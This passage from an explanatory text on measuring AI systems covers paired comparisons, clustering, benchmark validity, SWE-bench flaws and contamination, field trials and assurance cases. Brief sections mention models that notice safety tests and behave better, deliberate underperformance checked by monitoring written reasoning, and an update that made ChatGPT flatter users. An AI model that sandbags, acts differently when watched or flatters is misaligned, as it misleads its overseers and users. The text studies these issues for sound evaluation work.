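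Tasks that every system solves, or that none solves, don't help distinguish between systems. In Nguyen's largest experiment, five versions of an agent attempted 231 tasks four times each. All five versions failed 135 of the tasks on every attempt and solved 13 on every attempt, so any difference between versions had to come from the other 83.

The scoring rule can decide the ranking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked 16 agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. GPT-6.1 Terra produced a correct program for every task and Kimi K3 for only 28, but Kimi K3 ranks higher because the score is the average share of running time saved. The provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs. The model scores 59.4% if those runs count as failures and 65.6% if those tasks are excluded. Both figures are defensible, so evaluators should settle such rules before they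 see any results.

The baselines should include the simplest method that might work equally well. The retailer, for example, could test a version that pastes the customer's last few conversations into the prompt. If this version does as well as the full memory system, the retailer has evidence that remembering helps, but not that the full system is needed.

### Crediting a difference to one component

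Everything that evaluators keep the same removes a rival explanation for the result.

| What stays the same | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | One version had easier tasks or a more lenient marker |
| Model and settings | One version used a better model |
| Tools and permissions | One version could find or do more |
| Other instructions | One version had a better prompt |
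| Tokens, time and retries | One version had more computation or more attempts |
| Machine and time of testing | One version ran on a slower server or after an update |

If two components change together, evaluators can't tell which one mattered. Changing a single component can also change several things, so evaluators then need extra baselines. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether long instructions written for a particular profession, such as bioinformatician, help a model answer scientific questions. It compared them with four alternatives: a one-line prompt, the opening sentence of the professional instructions, a general guide to scientific rigour, and instructions of similar length for an unrelated profession.

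On one set of questions, the model answered correctly at the first attempt 71.6% of the time with the professional instructions and 54.0% with the one-line prompt. Almost all of the gap arose because the provider's server often dropped requests that had the short prompt. The general guide and the unrelated instructions prevented this about as well as the matching ones, so the benefit came from the length or format of the prompt rather than from expertise. When Kassis repeated the dropped requests, the scores were 72.2% and 71.4%. Across nine sets of questions, the professional instructions changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2).

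Equal token limits can put agents with long instructions at a disadvantage, because an agent sends its instructions to the model again at every step. Kassis also gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems, with a limit of 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes for each attempt. Agents with the professional instructions solved 46.7%, and agents with the one-line prompt solved 56.7%. Agents with the professional instructions reached a limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 for the others. Among the first-round attempts that finished, the success rates were almost identical (87.9% and 87.8%). This doesn't prove that only the length of the instructions did harm, because the instructions also affected which attempts finished. The professional instructions lowered the success rate by 10 points under these limits, but the gap might shrink with a larger budget.

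Versions given the same budget can also use different amounts of it, as probably happened when Kim and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents. Evaluators should therefore report how much each version used.

Even a perfectly controlled ablation measures a component's effect only in combination with the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues found that one change made a program 1.01 times as fast on its own and 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place, so someone who tested the first change alone would have discarded it.

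### Four points on 500 tasks

Suppose the retailer's assistant completes 310 of 500 tasks with memory (62%) and 290 without it (58%). The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the retailer drew a new sample of tasks. If the two versions had worked on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 4-point difference, from about −2 to +10. The memory might help a great deal, or it might do slight harm.

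But both versions attempted the same tasks, so the retailer can compare them task by task. Suppose both complete 270 tasks and both fail 170. The version with memory alone completes 40, and the version without memory alone completes 20. The 440 tasks with the same outcome don't favour either version. If b = 40, c = 20 and n = 500, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √59.2 / 500 ≈ 0.015.

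The interval is now about +1 to +7 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test also indicates a difference. If memory had no effect, each of the 60 tasks on which the two versions' results differed would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Pairing helps here because the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the version with memory completed 120 tasks that the other failed, and failed 100 that the other completed, the difference would still be 4 points, but the paired interval would again be about −2 to +10. The two percentages are therefore not enough to calculate the paired interval. Evaluators have to publish the result for each task, or at least how many tasks each version completed that the other failed.

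Much current practice goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper from Anthropic that gives formulas for the standard errors of evaluation scores. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on statistical methods, accepts these formulas for large samples but calls the approach "very myopic". It recommends generalised linear models, an older and broader family of methods that NIST has also adopted.

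### Related tasks and repeated runs

The calculation above assumes that the 500 tasks are independent. Suppose instead that they concern 20 fictional customers, with 25 tasks each. If the assistant has stored one customer's details badly, it may fail many of that customer's tasks. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If m is the number of tasks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the paired differences on two tasks in the same cluster, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

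1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The paired interval widens from about +1 to +7 back to about −2 to +10, so even this weak correlation cancels the benefit of pairing. Adding more tasks for the same 20 customers would help little, so the retailer needs more customers.

Repeated runs are a special case of clustering. Three attempts at each of 500 tasks do not give 1,500 independent results, because an assistant that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Repeats are still necessary because they show how much the result depends on chance. In the three rounds of Kassis's bioinformatics experiment, the professional instructions changed the success rate by −11.7, −18.3 and 0.0 points, so the third round alone would have shown no difference.

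Liu and colleagues ran most agents once per task but ran GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview three times. The standard deviations of their scores between runs were 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. GPT-6 Astra leads Hy4-Preview by 2.0 points in the published ranking, so another run could easily reverse their order.

### DreamBench-SWE

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) combines most of these controls in one experiment. Its 60 tasks, called traps, test whether a programming agent remembers what happened in earlier sessions. In a typical trap, a reviewer says early on that certain exported files must carry a particular random marker. In the third session, the agent has to write code that passes hidden tests only if it reproduces the marker exactly. The marker no longer appears in the instructions or the agent's files, so the agent has to remember it.

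All versions used the same model (GPT-5.5), harness, tools and limit on the amount of memory they could read. But the most elaborate memory, a hybrid, used a language model to reorganise its notes between sessions, while a simple baseline stored events word for word. Singh acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully equal and reports the extra cost separately.

Each version attempted each of the 60 traps three times. The hybrid memory succeeded in 95 of 180 attempts and the word-for-word memory in 89. Singh used traps, not attempts, as the statistical units. The test randomly swapped the labels of the two systems on whole traps, which produced a difference at least as large as the real one 52% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer the more elaborate hybrid memory.

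In two categories of trap, the agent without memory succeeded in all 18 attempts, so Singh sets these categories aside as uninformative about memory. But the agent with word-for-word memory failed all 18, which suggests that its notes misled it. Across the other traps it succeeded 89 times, compared with 3 for the agent without memory. The overall scores of 89 and 21 therefore combine a very large benefit from memory with a smaller harm.

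Singh then designed a second experiment and fixed its rules before seeing the results. This prevents an experimenter from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one. The plan included six comparisons against the agent without memory. Six tests at the usual 5% threshold can have up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so Singh used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on.

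Three of the six planned systems failed technical checks and never ran. Singh still included them in the correction for multiple comparisons, giving each a p-value of 1, so the correction stayed as strict as planned. The other three systems all beat the agent without memory, with corrected p-values no higher than 0.0013.

One of these three, a version of Mem0 that stores text literally, succeeded 97 times, compared with 82 for the word-for-word memory (p = 0.027). But this comparison was secondary in the plan, and the p-value rose to 0.22 when Singh counted only the majority outcome of each trap's three attempts. Singh does not claim that Mem0 is better.

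The Mem0 configuration of the same name had succeeded only 20 times in the original experiment. Such a large increase probably reflects how Mem0 was connected to the test rather than how well it stores and retrieves information. Almost any system can look good against a badly connected baseline, so evaluators should check that each baseline works properly before they count its failures.

### When no difference appears

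Singh points out that failing to find a difference does not show that two systems are equal. If the interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 points, a difference of 8 is as compatible with the results as no difference.

To show that two systems are practically equal, evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then test whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

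Suppose the retailer would ignore differences of up to 2 points, and the two versions disagree on 12% of tasks, as in the example above. On 500 tasks, even an exact tie would give a 90% interval of about ±2.5 points, which is too wide to rule out a difference of more than 2 points. If the versions really are equal, the retailer needs about 2,600 independent tasks for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 2 points. A small experiment that finds "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence of equality.

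Nguyen tested whether a workstation gave the same results as the hosted machines of a programming competition. The same agent attempted 24 tasks on both. It succeeded in 8 of 48 attempts on the hosted machines (16.7%) and 25 of 168 on the workstation (14.9%). The rates are close, but every success came from the same six tasks, and the 95% interval for each workstation run's difference from the hosted rate was more than 33 percentage points wide. Nguyen concludes that equal performance is "not refuted, not established".

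Nguyen ran a larger experiment on four ways a local setup might accidentally send the model different prompts from the competition's. The null result was more useful: across 4,620 runs, none of the four had a detectable effect on the success rate, and after correction for the four comparisons, the intervals were compatible with a success rate up to 5.1 points lower or 3.5 points higher. Someone who had decided in advance to ignore differences of up to 6 points could therefore treat the setups as equal, but a 3-point margin would be too narrow.

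### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often try several versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. Nguyen tried to improve a small coding agent in three rounds. In each round, Nguyen compared several versions with the unchanged agent on 48 tasks, then compared the best version with the unchanged agent again on new tasks.

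| What the versions changed | Lead of the best version | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a limit on thinking | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| The way the agent edits files | +1.0 | −0.39 | 0.60 |
| An added step by a second agent | +5.2 | +4.10 | 0.04 |

The first round had five new versions. Nguyen estimates that if all five had been no better than the unchanged agent, the best would still have led it by 2.4 points on average, and by 6.2 points or more about 9% of the time.

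Before each test on new tasks, Nguyen fixed a rule for accepting the change. The average gain had to be at least 3.45 points, with a p-value of 0.025 or less in a significance test that treated software projects as clusters. At least three projects had to improve, and the gain had to remain positive whichever project Nguyen left out. The new version could take at most 1.2 times as long as the old one. The agent with the added step met every condition except the p-value, and Nguyen reports its improvement as "not confirmed".

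This rule also rejects some real improvements. Nguyen had estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. The added step may well be useful, and testing it on tasks from other projects would help show whether it is.

### These tasks or tasks like them

A comparison can show that a change helps on the tasks tested without showing that it would help on others. The agent succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts with the added step and 97 without it. This gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation Nguyen would expect from chance variation between runs, so the step very probably helps on these 128 tasks. But the gain was concentrated in a few projects, so it might not carry over to other projects.

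NIST's AI 800-3, introduced in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because only the estimate of generalised accuracy includes uncertainty about which questions are in the benchmark.

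The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), suits generalised accuracy but overestimates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. For Nguyen's unchanged agent, it gives 1.75 points. The variation between repeated runs of the same tasks gives only 1.01 points, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others.

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method called a generalised linear mixed model, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

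log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question,

where p is the chance of a correct answer and the difficulties are random draws from a wider population. The method often gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages do, but it relies on more assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data.

A fair comparison also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. One set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question, but their scores varied more from question to question. An average score hides this difference, which matters to a user who will ask the same kind of question every day.

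A well-run comparison establishes a difference between particular configured systems, on tasks like those tested, under a particular scoring rule and budget. Short statements of results usually leave out these conditions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. If the retailer's paired interval still excludes zero after allowing for clusters of customers, the retailer can say that this memory helps this model complete more tasks of this kind.

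## What a benchmark result leaves unproven

A benchmark score alone does not show that a system can reason, that it actually solved the tasks it passed, or that it will be useful at work. Nor does a failure show that the system lacks an ability. People often draw these conclusions, which may be true but go beyond the tasks tested.

### From a score to a quality

Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so researchers choose tasks that seem to require it and count the successes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as how well a benchmark's score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure.

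Psychologists check construct validity in several ways. Suppose the retailer has a test of its assistant's helpfulness. If the test contains only delivery questions, it leaves out part of what customers need, so it lacks content validity. If versions of the assistant with higher scores later get fewer repeat complaints, the test has predictive validity. The scores should also correlate with other measures of helpfulness and not with unrelated qualities. If they correlate more strongly with answer length than with customers' ratings, the test may be measuring length.

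Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to find out how often researchers address such questions. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
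| Takes all its tasks from whatever data was easily available | 12.3% |
| Takes some of its tasks this way | another 27.0% |
| Chooses tasks at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Experts dispute 47.8% of the benchmarks' definitions of what they measure, such as "harmlessness", and only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. Easily available tasks can also mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME questions therefore doesn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers.

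These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (mean kappa 0.52). They also describe what researchers reported. A benchmark without a definition could still measure something useful, but its users would have no way to judge whether it does.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows that a benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Its questions require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they saw the originals in training. Bean and colleagues still consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less satisfied with its use as a measure of logical reasoning.

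Even when models' scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together, the benchmarks may not be measuring a shared ability such as general reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. With factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for the qualities behind a set of scores, Kearns found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor (R² = 0.47), and Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for size.

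Kearns's alternative builds size into the calculation. If model j has nⱼ parameters, its vector of abilities cⱼ and its task scores sⱼ (after a transformation that allows for guessing) are

cⱼ = w log nⱼ + εⱼ and sⱼ = L cⱼ + eⱼ.

The weights w describe how much each ability grows with size, and L describes how much each task depends on each ability. The errors eⱼ account for quirks of individual tasks, such as an awkward answer format. This method found two main factors, which explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation, rather than a single dominant one.

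The evidence for the new method is mixed. A version with the transformation but without model size found almost the same factors, so the transformation probably explains the change. The new factors still correlate with model size, but this doesn't prove they are mere proxies for it, since larger models may really be better at reasoning. When Kearns predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the new method had a lower average error than an existing one (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Researchers can therefore frame construct validity as a statistical question, but they can't yet answer it dependably.

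A result in familiar units can still need interpretation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well human time measures difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

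The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, unless METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

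### From passing to solving

A benchmark counts a task as solved when its scorer accepts the result. In 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which evaluators can use to check that only a system with the relevant ability can pass a task and that the scorer accepts only real solutions. They found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. Some of the simulated customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct result is an unchanged database, which is also what an idle agent leaves. Evaluators can find this kind of fault with little effort by running an idle agent themselves.

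Scorers can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug in a public software project and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 to fix an older one, by having three experts review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains the decision, reports that engineers audited the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

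In one task, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation". This name is not in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three faults, only one of which is in the description. Nguyen's precaution of running a known correct fix through each task's tests would miss both flaws, because programmers wrote the tests to go with that fix.

The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the other 362. Those may instead have tests that are too lenient, a flaw that is more likely among tasks that models usually pass.

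OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model had seen test questions or answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that was not explicitly requested in the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized material, over up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

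This proves exposure but does not show how many points each model gained from it. Strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody can correct a published score by adjusting it in one direction. Contamination also distorts comparisons between models more than strict tests do, because two models face the same tests but one may have seen many more of the answers.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that people can repair or replace them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own equipment. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken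 too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

In that audit, a process led by AI agents judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. By the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound. The best model scored 80.3%, so even if it passed every sound task, at least 7.7 percentage points of its score came from broken ones. By the engineers' count, at least 14 points did. Some of these passes may be real solutions that happened to match a strict test, and others may be incomplete fixes that passed a lenient one.

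Such flaws weaken some conclusions more than others. Claude Opus 4.5's higher score on SWE-bench Pro with Anthropic's harness is still evidence that the harnesses differ, since both were tested on the same tasks. The score of 55.4% is much weaker evidence that the model solved that share of the tasks.

Private test sets protect better against leaks. For OpenAI's GDPval, for example, professionals wrote the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults, and OpenAI found the faults in both versions of SWE-bench by reading the tests. As a compromise, Bean and colleagues suggest publishing most of a benchmark and holding back some tasks. A model that does much better on the public tasks was probably exposed to them beforehand. Audits are also getting easier, because AI models can now inspect thousands of attempts for signs of a faulty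 task.

### From a test to real use

Code that passes sound tests the model has never seen may still fall short of what users need. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

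Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the score from the automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

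The adjustment is less certain than this standard error suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With 47 patches, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% would have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The gap would remain, since it was 35 points without any adjustment, but its size is uncertain.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, which means a wrong solution had passed the tests. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These patches had solved the benchmark's task, but a maintainer would still have had to rewrite them.

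METR draws a narrow conclusion because the models had one attempt each, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after feedback, and because better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. When the analysis included only the leading model of each period, this difference fell from 9.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

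The benchmark covers a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain, who examined it for Epoch AI, call it one of the best public tests of coding agents but note that it consists of simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Other benchmarks are even less like the work people want AI systems to do. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with the help of a language model. They looked for benchmarks that test whole processes made up of realistic public-sector tasks and that report cost and fairness between groups of people. No benchmark met all their criteria. They did not assess whether anyone could build such an ideal benchmark, so the result is better evidence of a gap in existing benchmarks than of negligence by the people who designed them.

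Few evaluations measure a system's effects over time. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers and found technical measures such as accuracy or speed in 83%, measures of trust or usability in 30%, and measures that followed a system over time in 5%. These figures warrant some caution because the review also reports technical measures in 96% of the academic papers and 87% of the industry ones, and the overall figure cannot be lower than both.

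In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that its offline evaluations had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured flattery. A small trial with real users had also gone well, but it recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so testing in real use does not help if the measure is wrong.

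Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, describes three overlapping server faults that made its models' answers worse for several weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained before Anthropic's evaluations detected anything, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Earlier benchmark scores could not have revealed these faults, because they came from running the same model in a different environment.

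In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts of task length with new figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. These figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index of many scores, and each company has its own mix of work and its own way of judging success. An error in any of these steps could change the ratios considerably. The ratios are a good reason to doubt that a time horizon carries over directly to office work, but they don't reliably measure the difference.

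A field trial is the best response to such doubts. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. At the time, the best models could complete about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Much better tools have since replaced the ones tested, but the method is still sound, and it measured what the programmers' employers would care about.

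The retailer could run a similar trial by giving the version with memory to a random half of its customers and counting how many people in each half have to contact it again about the same problem. If versions with higher benchmark scores regularly do better in such trials, the retailer can trust the benchmark more and run fewer trials. METR's study offers some support for using benchmarks this way, since the models' acceptance rates rose with their test scores.

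AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, for example because a scenario is too tidy or a company's name is obviously invented. A model that detects a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Tests built from real conversations are harder to detect, but evaluators can rarely be sure that a model has not detected them.

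### From failing to lacking an ability

A low score is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. An unsuitable harness held back Qwen3.8-27B, and a poor prompt, a small budget or a faulty task can also lower a score. OpenAI's auditors examined tasks that a strong model kept failing and found that most were flawed. Evaluators call bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and someone else may do it better after the test with a new harness or a clever prompt.

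A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed if given more attempts. Suppose a model fails to break into a test network in 100 independent attempts. By the rule of three, its chance of success per attempt could still be 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Bean and colleagues mention a study of dangerous abilities in which the best results came from answers that the model was unlikely to give. Those answers showed that the model could complete the tasks, though it seldom would.

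To argue that a model lacks an ability, evaluators have to try hard to elicit it. They can give the model good tools, train it further on similar tasks and raise its budget. If its score is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not found its limit. A score that levels off well before then is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. Evaluators can also give hints or complete part of the task. A model that fails even after they have completed the first half of an attack is further from succeeding than one that fails only at the first step. Reading the records of failed attempts can rule out trivial causes, such as a broken tool or a refusal to take part.

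A model might also do badly on purpose, which is harder to detect than a refusal. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR addressed this possibility before the release of GPT-5. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and concluded that it was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions relevant to whether the results were misleading. The review works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and the checklist depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

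Tasks that the best models fail are also becoming hard to find. When a model passes nearly every task, its score sets a lower limit on its ability but provides little information about the upper limit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and METR had only guesses at how long many of those would take a person.

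METR had enlarged the suite weeks earlier from 170 to 228 tasks, raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). With so few difficult tasks, the estimates also depend heavily on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

By November, the evaluators had added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, a task four times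 too long for today's models would come within reach in eight months, so new tasks soon go out of date. A statement that models cannot yet do something should therefore include a date and the name of the best model tested.

The November study included work that no program can score. Newsroom America recounts that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are good evidence that current models do worse at tasks that call for judgement than at programming. They are much weaker evidence that the models can't do such tasks, since a different prompt, or feedback on a first draft, might have produced a useful design.

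For this reason, developers should be cautious about basing a safety claim on a lack of skill. Suppose testers spend a week trying and failing to persuade the retailer's assistant to grant a refund above its limit. Later customers may be more inventive, and an updated model may be easier to persuade. If the order system itself rejects any refund above the limit, the retailer does not need to know how easily the assistant can be persuaded.

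## Matching claims to methods in one argument

The retailer has five claims about its assistant and four ways to test them, but it still has to work out which results support which claims. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, a document that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it through an explicit argument. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

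### From evidence to a top claim

An assurance case is a tree with the main claim at the top, for example that the assistant is fit to serve customers unsupervised. Sub-claims, such as the retailer's claim about customers' notes, are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom. At every junction, the author has to explain why the claims below justify the one above.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of assurance case, in which the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them. In many existing cases, they only suggest it. A guarantee usually requires an extra claim, called a side-claim. Suppose the retailer argues that notes can't reach another customer because they can't do so through the database, the logs or the backups. The side-claim is that there is no other route. Once the retailer has written it down, a reviewer can ask for evidence of it.

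In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby add that evidence should enter the argument in two steps, first as a claim about "something measured" and then as a claim about "something useful". They illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, but these counts left out the planes that were lost. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour on the engine, even though the fuselage had more holes per square foot, because planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back.

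Evidence also has to separate a claim from its opposite. If E is the evidence and C the claim, one measure of its weight is the logarithm of

P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence has no weight.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which the retailer could meet in these forms:

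- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, a customer complains of having seen somebody else's address.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that the program recording failures had crashed during the soak test.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. The soak test may have been faultless but taken place in a quiet week.

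In Assurance 2.0, the team investigates each defeater. If it proves correct, the team has to change the system or the argument, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt if its effect is negligible. If it proves mistaken, the team records why, since later reviewers may have the same worry. A correct defeater usually shows that a claim is unsupported, not that it is false. For example, a gap in the retailer's argument about notes doesn't prove that any notes have leaked.

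Reviewers can use earlier cases to search for defeaters more systematically. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording details such as the claim a defeater affects, its assumptions, its severity and the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to argue that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

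*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports how many of the known defeaters a team has resolved, as "x out of y". The method doesn't define how much confidence resolving each defeater adds, so a team that resolved nine trivial defeaters but left a fatal one would report nine out of ten.

### Safety cases for AI and their critics

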